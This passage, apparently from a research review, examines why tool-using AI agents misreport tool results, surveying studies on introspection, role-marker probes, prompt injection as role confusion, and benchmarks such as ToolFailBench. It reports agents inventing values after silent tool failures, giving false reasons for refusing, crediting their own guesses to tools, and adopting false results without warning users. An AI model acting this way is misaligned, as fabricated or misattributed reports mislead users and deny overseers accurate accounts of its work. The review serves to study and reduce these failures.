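Later studies support the basic finding but suggest the ability is cruder than it first seemed. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the finding in an open model with 32 billion parameters. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many prompts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something had happened but couldn't identify it, and made up common, concrete concepts instead. *Latent Introspection* also cites evidence that models can't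 reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text they read. Much of the effect may therefore be a general sensitivity to anything unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is a little more encouraging on this point, since it identifies network components that influence which position in the text a model names as the injection site.

Another objection is that an injection might cause an accurate report without going through the state the model is reporting. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they consider the detection test the best existing answer to it, because a pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

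In principle, a trace of this kind could protect an agent from substitution. The model was inclined to write 1,450, so the trace should mark that number as the model's own and mark 1,187, which was unexpected, as coming from outside. But the agent would have to use the trace while writing its report, without being asked about sources.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, suggest that models rarely mention text inserted into their earlier turns unless asked about it. They replaced some of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations with text from elsewhere and tested 14 models. Several models did well when asked which turns were foreign. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an 80% chance of rating a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned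 the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

Another of their experiments is some evidence against the view that substitution comes from confusing sources. Wang and colleagues collected harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent games over blockbusters, and inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for the opposite. They recorded whether the model recognised that it had not written the text, and whether it returned to its usual answer. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.08). When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of trials, and recognised the insertion but followed it in 4%. A model can evidently return to its own answer without determining who wrote the competing text. The same could be true when that text is a tool result.

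### Role markers and writing style

A tool's reply in a transcript comes with a role marker or label, so an agent shouldn't need subtle traces to identify it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent these markers internally. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from a token's activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the differences that the markers caused.

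Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short gardening conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's. The team found a similar pattern in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using 200 real conversations. When they marked users' messages as tool output, the probe still gave a 76–88% probability that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

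The markers must leave some trace, or the probe would have had nothing to learn. Style appears to leave the same kind of trace, only stronger. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of who is speaking doesn't simply follow the labels. The probe's readings also predicted how the models went on to treat the text. But this type of probe detects only one simple kind of pattern, so it could miss information about the marker that survives elsewhere in the network in another form. Much larger models may also behave differently.

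Wang and colleagues found that models from the leading developers also rely on surface cues when asked who wrote something. When another model reworded a passage of reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to say they hadn't written it, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own turns from those of other models in transcripts of coding agents, which consist largely of tool calls, but it was near chance on chat logs. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the task in it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the software had inserted hidden formatting tags. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers.

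Relying on style would do little harm for many tool results, because a table of stock figures or a block of structured data looks like tool output and is labelled as such. The risk is greater when a tool returns prose, as a search engine or a second model might, or when an agent keeps its own estimates in a neat table. If an agent invented a figure and wrote it in the style of a database report, the figure would look like tool output from the moment it was written. The made-up "Per" answers in Soni's benchmark were text of this sort.

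### How far the human analogy goes

Language models seem to infer sources from the features of the text in front of them, much as people do when judging a memory, and some of their errors resemble human ones. Claiming the successful transcript as their own resembles people's tendency to guess the source that fits best. The models' lean towards "external" in the delayed word-pair test looks like the externalisation bias that Garrison and colleagues reported. But the direction of that bias in people varies with the task, so the match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

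The analogy is less convincing for memory. A person who has forgotten where they heard something usually can't replay the conversation, but an agent rereads its transcript each time it writes a token. As long as the tool's reply remains in the context window, the transcript shows where it came from. So an agent that attributes its own estimate to the database has failed to use a label that was available. This is different from forgetting the source, and in principle easier to fix.

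Models also differ from people in how they respond to related words. People easily think of a word that goes naturally with its partner, and are more likely to mistake such a word for one they were given. Ranjan and colleagues found that the models copied the given word slightly more reliably when the pair was closely related, perhaps because the word was closer to what the model would have produced itself. If so, a model's expectations make it more likely to copy a tool's value correctly when the value is unsurprising, and less likely when it is surprising.

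Young points out, however, that many reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning once the user sends a new message, because the template or the developer's interface removes it from the transcript. According to documentation Young quotes, newer Claude models keep it by default, but Young's informal checks suggested that Claude Code still drops it. Removal typically happens between user messages, not between tool calls. One commenter described losing a file this way after the model had fetched it as part of its reasoning.

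The human analogy fits best here. Suppose the agent reasoned its way to 1,450 and wrote the number in a reply, but the transcript no longer contains the reasoning. In the notation used for human memory, O is now zero, and the number reads like a plain fact. If the software has also removed the database's reply, the agent cannot recover the source, and any source it reported would be a guess.

The word-pair results are weak evidence of how often this happens in current agents. The six models are small or medium-sized by present standards, and the best of them at telling sources apart did far better than the rest, so the average is a poor basis for extrapolation. The task tests whether models can tell the user's words from their own, and Ranjan and colleagues list tool outputs among the sources they did not test. A single word also has no true value that the model might already know. Most importantly,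 the models had to answer a question about sources, whereas an agent has to report a value. It could do that correctly by copying the right tokens, even if it were very bad at explaining where the value came from.

A more telling experiment would give an agent a tool result that contradicts its expectation, and vary whether the agent writes down its estimate beforehand and how many steps separate the result from the report. If agents lose track of sources in the transcript, they should report the expected value in place of the tool's more often when they have written it down and when there are more steps in between. They should also sometimes make the reverse mistake and present the tool's figure as their own estimate. If an agent misreports a figure straight after a single query, with no estimate in its transcript, it can't have confused two written numbers, so the fault would have to lie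 in how the network combines the value it has just read with the one it expected.

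## The view that the model's own answer outweighs the tool's result

On this view, the model already has an answer when the tool's result arrives, and that answer can outweigh the result even when the agent has kept perfect track of where each number came from. If the stock database returns 1,187 pumps and the model expected 1,450, the model treats the lower figure as a mistake and reports 1,450. This could also explain misreports that come straight after a single query. If the view is right, agents should substitute their own answer more often when they are surer of it and when the tool's value is harder to believe.

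Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give a clear example from mathematics. A model had to find the smallest distance, a, between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and give a². With u = x², the squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is

$$u + \left(\frac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81$$

This is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The tool returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18.

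Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 runs in which open models wrote and ran Python code to solve problems. Of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, 40–60% contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For each of four models on each of four sets of problems, at least 15% of the errors were runs in which the program was right and the model ignored it. How common this is overall depends on how often the model errs. If it accounts for 15% of the errors, it occurs in about 2% of all problems for a model that gets 85% right, and in more than 10% for one that gets 30% right.

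This is good evidence that a model's own answer can outweigh the tool's result, but the runs aren't quite cases of substitution. The model answered a maths question without reporting that the program had returned 18. There was also some reason to doubt the program's result, since the tool only ran code that the model had written.

### When a tool contradicts the model's memory

Soni's ToolFailBench comes closer to testing what models report. It contains 1,000 tasks, 200 each from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A quarter of them need no tool. In the other 750, a mock tool returns a value that contradicts the one a model has probably memorised. The model reads the question and decides whether to call a tool. After a valid call, it receives the prepared value and must answer without calling a tool again. This procedure separates skipping a tool from ignoring its result,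 but it prevents the model from repeating the query to check a suspicious result. A rule-based program and two language models label each response, and the majority label is used.

Of the 19 models that Soni compared, 17 ignored the result in fewer than 6% of the 750 tasks. The exceptions were two Llama 3.1 models. The last column of this table counts only the tasks in which the model made a valid call, because otherwise there was no result to ignore.

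| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Ignored the result, if it made a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 38.3% |

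Skipping the tool was the more common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Skipped calls include refusals and badly formatted requests, but when a model skips the tool and answers from memory, the user still gets the value the model expected. A model that is sure of its answer might be more likely to skip the tool, in which case its confidence would cause the error before there was any result to outweigh. ToolFailBench doesn't test this.

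The comparison between small and large models fits this view poorly. In both families with a small and a large version, the larger model ignored fewer results. Larger models usually remember more facts, so they should have ignored more if strong memories were the main cause. However, larger models also tend to follow instructions better, and Soni's finance prompt, for example, told them never to replace the tool's value with a remembered one. The rates were therefore measured under a rule against departing from the tool's value, and could be higher in agents without one.

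For the median model, excluding the two Llamas, the share of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and company valuations interfere with the model's use of the tool's figures. This is plausible, but the scoring may have widened the gap. The comparison uses only the rule-based program, which can mistake a faithful paraphrase for an error, and models are likely to round or reformat financial figures. The three raters also agreed least on finance, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.71 for cybersecurity (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

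Soni didn't ask the models the same questions without the tool, so the results can't show that the wrong values came from memory.

### Agents that abandon correct answers

Other experiments suggest that agents trust their tools too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and falsified the tools' outputs. In the web search tasks, a language model rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions to support a wrong answer. In the summarising tasks, a second model, or sub-agent, read documents for the agent and returned summaries that each contained one false main claim. In the arithmetic tasks, the agent ran code, and software changed every number in the output by a factor of up to two and sometimes reversed its sign.

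They measured how often the false content ended up in the agent's final answer. They also calculated this rate for the questions the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Model's accuracy without the tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it, if the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
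| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. Several switched to Albert II, a monkey that flew on an earlier rocket, after reading false search results. On 90 of the search questions, the more capable GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted 49–59% of the false answers. When they had been right without searching, they adopted 33–40%. When Yang and colleagues combined a retrieval tool with code execution and falsified the results of both, average accuracy fell from over 98% to 20–26%.

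Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, ran the check that Soni's design leaves out. They asked five small open models 542 factual questions without a tool and required a best guess. Then they asked again with a tool result that the researchers knew was right or wrong. The table gives the range for the four models post-trained as assistants.

| Model's own answer | Tool's result | What the models did |
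|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept their own answer in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's value in 78.4–86.0% |

The models mostly followed the tool whether or not it was right. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, kept a correct answer in 21% of cases and followed a correct tool in 96%. The table's middle row shows that the models failed to follow a correct tool in only 7–14% of cases. This is an upper limit on how often they substituted their own answer, because it also includes refusals and answers that matched neither source. But models often have little confidence in a guess they were forced to make, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is very confident in a wrong answer.

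Agents may be less easily misled by a tool when they can check its output against an image. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about pictures. When the agent had the right answer and a tool then returned something false, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309). One possible reason for this resistance is that the model can still consult the picture, whereas it has no such support for a remembered fact.

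These studies agree with Soni's more than they seem to. In all but Xu and colleagues' study, agents often repeated a tool's value even when it contradicted what they remembered. Soni counts this as a success because the task is to report the value, whereas Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because the task is to answer a question correctly. An agent could satisfy both by writing that the search results name Albert II, although the first animal in orbit was Laika.

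Agents that adopt a false tool result hardly ever warn the user about it. In Yang and colleagues' search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false result included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave most of the warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 responses in which a model followed a wrong tool, and none acknowledged the disagreement. Yet when two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false number from the code tool, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64–73%.

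### Silent recovery

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what agents do after an altered tool result when they can still call working tools. It started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue. The experiment covered three models, six kinds of replacement and 3,175 altered runs.

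In 87.5% of the runs the researchers judged, the agent still reached the correct answer. The rate was 94–98% for GPT-4.1 and 71–78% for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the kind of replacement. This is compatible with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who falsified the results of every search. An agent whose later search results are unaltered can find the right answer without relying on its memory. The researchers also started from successful runs, which excluded questions that were too hard for the agent.

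In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that an earlier result had been wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually did not notice a wrong result written in fluent prose.

An agent that gives the right answer after a false search result, without mentioning the error, scores well on accuracy. But if it credits that answer to the search, it may have substituted its own answer for the result. The same habit would mislead the user whenever the agent's memory was wrong and the search result was right.

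### What decides which answer wins

If a model with a strong answer of its own is less likely to accept a tool's result, agents should adopt fewer false results about subjects they know well. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. In the search tasks, agents adopted 60% of false answers about facts that never change, 66% about facts that change slowly and 77% about facts that change fast. They adopted 24% of false claims about papers that came out before the models' training data ended, compared with 55% for later papers. But for search questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, the rate was 54–56% regardless of how fast the fact changes.

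How easily the model can check the result may matter as much. On arithmetic problems that the models could solve without a tool, they adopted 13% of the false results for addition and 58% for logarithms. A model can check a sum in a few tokens, but a logarithm to three decimal places takes much more work.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, measured confidence more directly, by recording the probability that a model gave to the correct answer before and after it used Python or Wikipedia. In some cases, the initial probability was higher than the probability they estimated the model would give with the tool. Using the tool in these cases turned a right answer into a wrong one 15.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the rest.

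Part of that difference is unavoidable, because only an answer that starts out right can become wrong, so Zhao and colleagues randomly reassigned the changes in confidence among the questions for comparison. In the real data, the probability of the correct answer fell from above one half to below it in 15.3% of the high-confidence cases, compared with 6.1% in the reshuffled data, or 10.2% when they shuffled only within the same dataset and level of difficulty. Most confident answers stayed right, but more of them became wrong than chance would explain.

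In one of their examples, the tool was right and the model drew the wrong conclusion. The question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which listed both 98,770 and "85 choose 3" as valid answers. Python confirmed that the two are equal. The model then switched to the option that listed only the number, again with a probability of 0.99, reasoning that a single figure was more direct.

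The plausibility of the result has a clearer effect. Yang and colleagues' agents adopted 68% of false search answers that could easily pass for real ones, 37% of invented names and absurd numbers, and 13% of answers taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. In the code tasks, they adopted 56% of false results that kept the right sign and 15% of those that reversed it. This fits the view, which predicts that agents reject a result more often when it is harder to believe. Varlamov and colleagues found a weaker pattern. When neither source was right, models repeated a wrong value less often if it was further from the truth. But none of the four assistant models was significantly better at keeping a correct answer when the wrong value was further off.

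The type of tool and the way the result is presented also matter, but not consistently. Six models adopted 40% of the false arithmetic results when they came from the code tool, but only 2% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. For web search, the rates were about the same, 75% and 77%. The arithmetic comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt for the code tool told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. Varlamov and colleagues found that presenting the value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result made two of five models less likely to repeat a wrong value, by 11 and 35 points, and made no clear difference to the other three.

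Even incidental wording can change how often a model follows a tool. Varlamov and colleagues' prompt included a sentence saying that the model could not call the tool again. Removing it made Llama 3.1 8B follow a correct tool 9.3 points less often, though the sentence contains no information about the tool's reliability. It's therefore risky to treat a measured rate of trust as a fixed trait of the model, because the rate also depends on the prompt and the tool.

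### When the model should believe its own answer

It isn't always a mistake for the model's answer to win. Suppose that an agent has worked out that a total is 491. It gives 491 a probability of 0.99 and 492 a probability of 0.001, with the rest spread over other numbers. The tool returns 492. Let ε be the chance that the tool returns 492 when the true total is 491, and assume that it almost always returns 492 when that is the true total. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 492 are then

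$$\frac{P(492 \mid \text{tool returns } 492)}{P(491 \mid \text{tool returns } 492)} \approx \frac{0.001}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the tool makes this mistake once in 10,000 calls, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of 492, and if it makes it once in 100 calls, they are about 10 to 1 in favour of 491. The odds are even at one mistake in 990 calls.

The tool's overall error rate differs from ε. If a tool is wrong once in 100 calls and its wrong values are spread evenly over 100 numbers, it returns 492 by mistake only once in 10,000 calls. A script that tends to miscount by one could make this particular mistake much more often. The agent's own errors count as well. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated information, false data and incorrect use of the tool, such as passing the wrong arguments, among the causes of conflict between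 tools and memory. If the agent queried the wrong warehouse, the database may have returned the correct total for that warehouse but not the total the agent needed.

The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is justified. If 491 deserves a probability of only 0.90 and 492 a probability of 0.01, the tool's answer is slightly more likely to be right, even if the tool makes that mistake once in 100 calls. Zhao and colleagues found reason to doubt models' confidence. They looked at wrong answers that models gave after using a tool, when the evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer. In 98% of these cases, the model still gave its answer a probability of at least 0.8.

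Zhao and colleagues have their own rule for how much a tool should influence an answer. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the correct answer is right. Let η be the model's log-odds before it uses the tool, ν the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and λ the authority the model gives the tool, from 0 to 1. The log-odds after revision are

$$\rho = (1-\lambda)\,\eta + \lambda\,\nu$$

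Zhao and colleagues prove that if η is at least as large as the average ν the tool can be expected to supply, the best value of λ is zero, and the model should ignore the tool. Suppose the model starts at 99% and the tool supports the same answer at 90%. Giving the tool half the authority lowers the model's confidence to about 97%, because the formula averages the two opinions. Bayes' rule instead adds new evidence to old, so independent evidence for an answer would raise confidence in it, however weak the evidence was. Both rules imply that a strong answer should survive a conflict with a weak source, but the averaging rule is a poor guide when the model and the tool agree.

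Whether agents trust tools too much therefore depends on how often real tools are wrong. Yang and colleagues falsified every result in the conditions that measured adoption, so an agent that usually trusts its tools was bound to do badly. The same trust helps when the tools work. Six of their models averaged 94% accuracy with unaltered search results, compared with about 53% without search. A high adoption rate is therefore weak evidence of too much trust. It is more worrying that agents sometimes accept "11" as the name of a chancellor or, without mentioning the disagreement, give up a calculation they can do correctly. In many of their errors, the maths models in Xu and colleagues' study trusted the tool too little, so agents do not all need correcting in the same direction.

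Whichever total the agent accepts, the faithful report is that the tool returned 492. A conflict between two answers can explain why an agent believes the value it expected, but does not by itself explain why it attributes that value to the tool. The answer format may explain the attribution. In Soni's finance tasks, for example, the sample answer in the prompt begins with "Per" and the name of the tool. A model that has settled on the remembered price and follows that format will falsely attribute that price to the tool, even if it never separately considered what the tool returned.

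### Attempts to change the balance

Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions. "Compare" told the model to compare the result with its existing knowledge. "Verify" told it to check in a different way if the two conflicted, and "disclose" told it to give the user the competing claims and the basis for each. The table shows how often six models adopted false results, with their accuracy when the results were correct in brackets.

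| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

"Verify" gave the best balance because it reduced adoption without lowering accuracy. "Compare" reduced adoption more for search and summaries, but it also made models less likely to accept correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 91% to 72%. Under the same instruction, it received a false answer from the search tool in only about half of its runs, compared with 90% normally, which suggests that it often didn't search. Telling a model to weigh a tool's result against its memory may therefore lead it to skip the tool.

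Labeling each search result's reliability as "low" and telling the models in the prompt to consider the label reduced the share of false answers they adopted from 75% to 70%. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, had a slightly smaller effect.

Further training was less reliable. Yang and colleagues trained three models on pairs of responses to a false result, in which one response resisted the result and the other adopted it. This lowered adoption by only one to five points. Fine-tuning on examples of successful runs made GPT-OSS-20B adopt false results 10–12 points more often and also made it less accurate when results were correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reduced adoption in only one of the three models.

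They also tried adding a pattern to the models' activations that separates false tool results from true ones. On 100 arithmetic problems, adding a small amount reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%. At the strongest setting, its accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. When the method reduced adoption in the other two models, their accuracy fell or barely improved.

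Varlamov and colleagues had more success with training, but only for some models. Fine-tuning made Gemma 2 9B keep correct answers 17 percentage points more often and follow correct tools 6 points more often, so it had become better at judging when to follow the tool. Mistral 7B kept correct answers 42 points more often but followed correct tools 28 points less often, so it seems to have become more distrustful of tools in general. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method they tested, including those that used prompts, the model also became less likely to decline when a tool returned an error or a question had no answer. Teaching a model to rely on its own answer can therefore make it more likely to answer anyway when a tool call fails.

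Limiting how much authority a prompt gives the evidence can also help. Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently, and added the same misleading clue to differently worded prompts. Averaged over three models, 50% of the answers became wrong when the prompt presented the clue as a tool's output, but only 19% did when the prompt also limited the clue's authority. When the prompt included a request to reflect, 69% became wrong. The clue was always misleading, so the test doesn't show whether limiting its authority would also make models reject good evidence.

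Xu and colleagues' method adjusts trust separately for each call. While the model writes code, their software records the probability p of the most likely token at each position and calculates

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

This is a geometric mean, so a few uncertain tokens lower it noticeably. If C is above a threshold, the software inserts an instruction to accept the program's output. Otherwise, it inserts one to reconsider both the reasoning and the code. Average accuracy rose for all eight models, by 4.1 to 7.5 points. The method uses the model's uncertainty about its code as a sign of how likely that particular result is to be wrong, which is close to what Bayes' rule requires. It works only when the model wrote the program, so it wouldn't help with a database or a search engine.

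Almost all of these methods are designed to change which answer the model believes. Only the "disclose" instruction is designed to elicit an honest account of the conflict. Yang and colleagues judged it by adoption and accuracy, and it had little effect on either, but neither measures whether the model reports the conflict honestly.

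## The view that agents fill in what a failed tool left out

On this view, most misreports happen because a tool fails and nothing in its reply indicates the failure. Suppose an agent is reporting how many pumps are in stock. The stock database is down, but its reply still has the status "ok" and an empty value. The reply looks like a success and the report has room for a number, so the agent writes the 1,450 it would have guessed. An agent can make this mistake without facing two conflicting answers or confusing where a number came from.

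If this view is right, agents should rarely misreport results when a failed tool returns an error message, and often when it doesn't. The values they report after a failure without an error message should also be ones they would have guessed without the tool. The evidence on the effect of error messages is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence on where the reported values come from.

### A test in which every call fails

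Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 items, spread evenly over eight types of failure and 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank, an HR database and a set of sensors. Each item asks for one exact value. The model has to call the tool once and may call it again on the next two turns, but it gets the same unusable payload every time. Because the accounts and products are fictional, the model can't remember their values. If it states a specific balance that the tool didn't return, it is guessing based on what balances usually look like.

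The bank balance that came back as "#Zx!!" is an example from this test. A second model sorts the responses into honest reports of the failure, hedged responses that give a value with a warning, fabrications, and unfaithful refusals, which give a false reason for withholding the value. The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. Only one of the 5,111 responses was hedged.

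The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 of the items. The other 336 ask for something the tool was never described as providing, so the model could truthfully refuse for that reason. One prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as an operator's prompt might. A neutral prompt left that instruction out.

| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, operator-style prompt |
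|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Status "ok", "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Status "ok", unreadable characters | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Stale | Status "ok", an outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Wrong fields | Status "ok", the needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty | Status "ok", no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Cut short | Status "ok", reply ends before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
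| Server error | Status "error" | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Status "error" | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All eight | | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Under the operator-style prompt, the model was honest in all 172 cases where the status announced an error (86 items for each of two failure types). If the true dishonest rate were p, the probability of seeing no dishonesty in 172 cases would be (1 − p)^172, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 1.7%. The real rate for announced failures is probably below about 2%, though this limit should be slightly higher because items from the same domain resemble each other. The overall dishonest rate of 14.1% is less informative because it depends on the mix of failures that Sethi and colleagues chose. For unannounced failures alone, the rate is 18.8%.

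Sethi and colleagues also audited the prompts that ship with nine agent frameworks, software kits for building agents. None includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool returns an error or nothing usable. They then tested three of the prompts and found dishonest rates of 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex runs replayed a single turn instead of letting the model call the tool again, and they included the items that the main analysis left out, so their rates aren't comparable with the 14.1%. These differences make it hard to attribute CrewAI's high rate to its prompt, which has the firmest instruction to give a final answer. The smolagents prompt ran under the same conditions as the main analysis and had a slightly lower rate than the researchers' own prompt.

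Three other models also fabricated more under the operator-style prompt, by 17 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 15 for its smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. Smaller models had higher rates overall. All four models are old by now, and most of the study tested only one of them. The grader is a model from the same family as that one, and Sethi and colleagues checked its labels against one person's on only 30 responses. The grader and that person agreed on 94% of those that were in scope. The contrast between announced and unannounced failures is far too large for grading errors to explain, but small differences between prompts or failure types are less certain.

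### Invented values and repeated ones

The fabrications include invented balances and repetitions of "#Zx!!", but only an invented balance shows that the model relied on an expectation, since a model that repeats "#Zx!!" has copied the tool's result exactly. Sethi and colleagues don't count the two separately, but the failure types give some idea of how many there were of each.

Redacted, corrupted and stale replies usually give the model something to repeat where the value should be. Going by the published percentages, these three types account for 46 of the 70 dishonest responses under the neutral prompt and 75 of the 97 under the operator-style prompt, which tells the model to rely on the tool's value. That instruction therefore added 29 dishonest responses for these types, while the number for all other failures went from 24 to 22. This is what one would expect if the model was often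 just copying. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because unfaithful refusals also fell from 12 to 1, and the published figures don't show which types of failure those refusals followed.

If most of the responses to redacted values were of the form "The balance is [REDACTED]", the 45.3% is much less alarming than it sounds, because the user can see that the balance is missing. An outdated balance that the agent presents as current is more dangerous, even though it also came from the tool.

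That leaves 22 dishonest responses out of 258 where the reply was empty, cut short or missing the field. Some of these probably contain invented values, and in others the model may have read missing data as zero or "none". The model may also have invented values in place of redacted ones. Based on the published results, the number of responses with invented values could be anywhere from a handful to nearly 100, but the effect of the instruction suggests it is towards the lower end.

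An earlier study reported a much higher rate, largely because of how it defined fabrication. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models 12 mock business tools that returned a success status with empty, null, malformed or incomplete data. Singh classified 56.6% of the 396 valid responses as fabrications. In one example, a tool returned a null value and the model said there seemed to be no profile data available for the user. Singh counts this as fabrication because the model presents a failure as a finding.

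However, a working database also returns an empty list with a success status when it has no matching record. An agent that writes "The database returned no record for this user" has reported the result correctly. If it writes "This user has no record", it has drawn a conclusion that the result may not support, as the factory agent did when it found no failures at the bonding station. Singh's example falls between the two, and a different grader could reasonably have called it honest.

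### Faults in working tools

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied longer tasks with tools that mostly worked. Their agents had a real file system, SQLite databases, a local web server and a limited command line. The 30 tasks required a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task, and each had a second route to the right answer. In each faulted run, the researchers' software targeted one call with one of nine faults. Some of these were real errors. For example, the operating system denied access to a file because the researchers had removed its permissions before the run.

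Four agents completed 2,100 faulted runs, and a judge model compared their final answers with the known correct ones. "Honest failure" means the agent either gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value the agent stated as fact. The table shows six of the nine faults.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
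| Partial result | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

In one run, the agent had to find a company's total revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows without any warning. The agent added them up and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

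The 38.3% may understate how often such results mislead agents. In 17 of the 324 runs with this fault, the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the call returned output the software couldn't degrade, such as a single row. That leaves 223 runs in which the agent received degraded data. If all the fabrications happened in those runs, their fabrication rate would be about 56%.

However, Kaynar and colleagues also count a total as fabrication when the agent gets it wrong for reasons unrelated to the fault, so part of each fabrication rate is ordinary error. They ran every task without a fault too, but they don't report how often the agents were wrong in those runs. Ordinary error may be why they still counted fabrication in 6–15% of runs with announced faults, while Sethi and colleagues found none under their operator-style prompt. It may also be because an agent with other tools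 can look elsewhere after an error and return the wrong figure.

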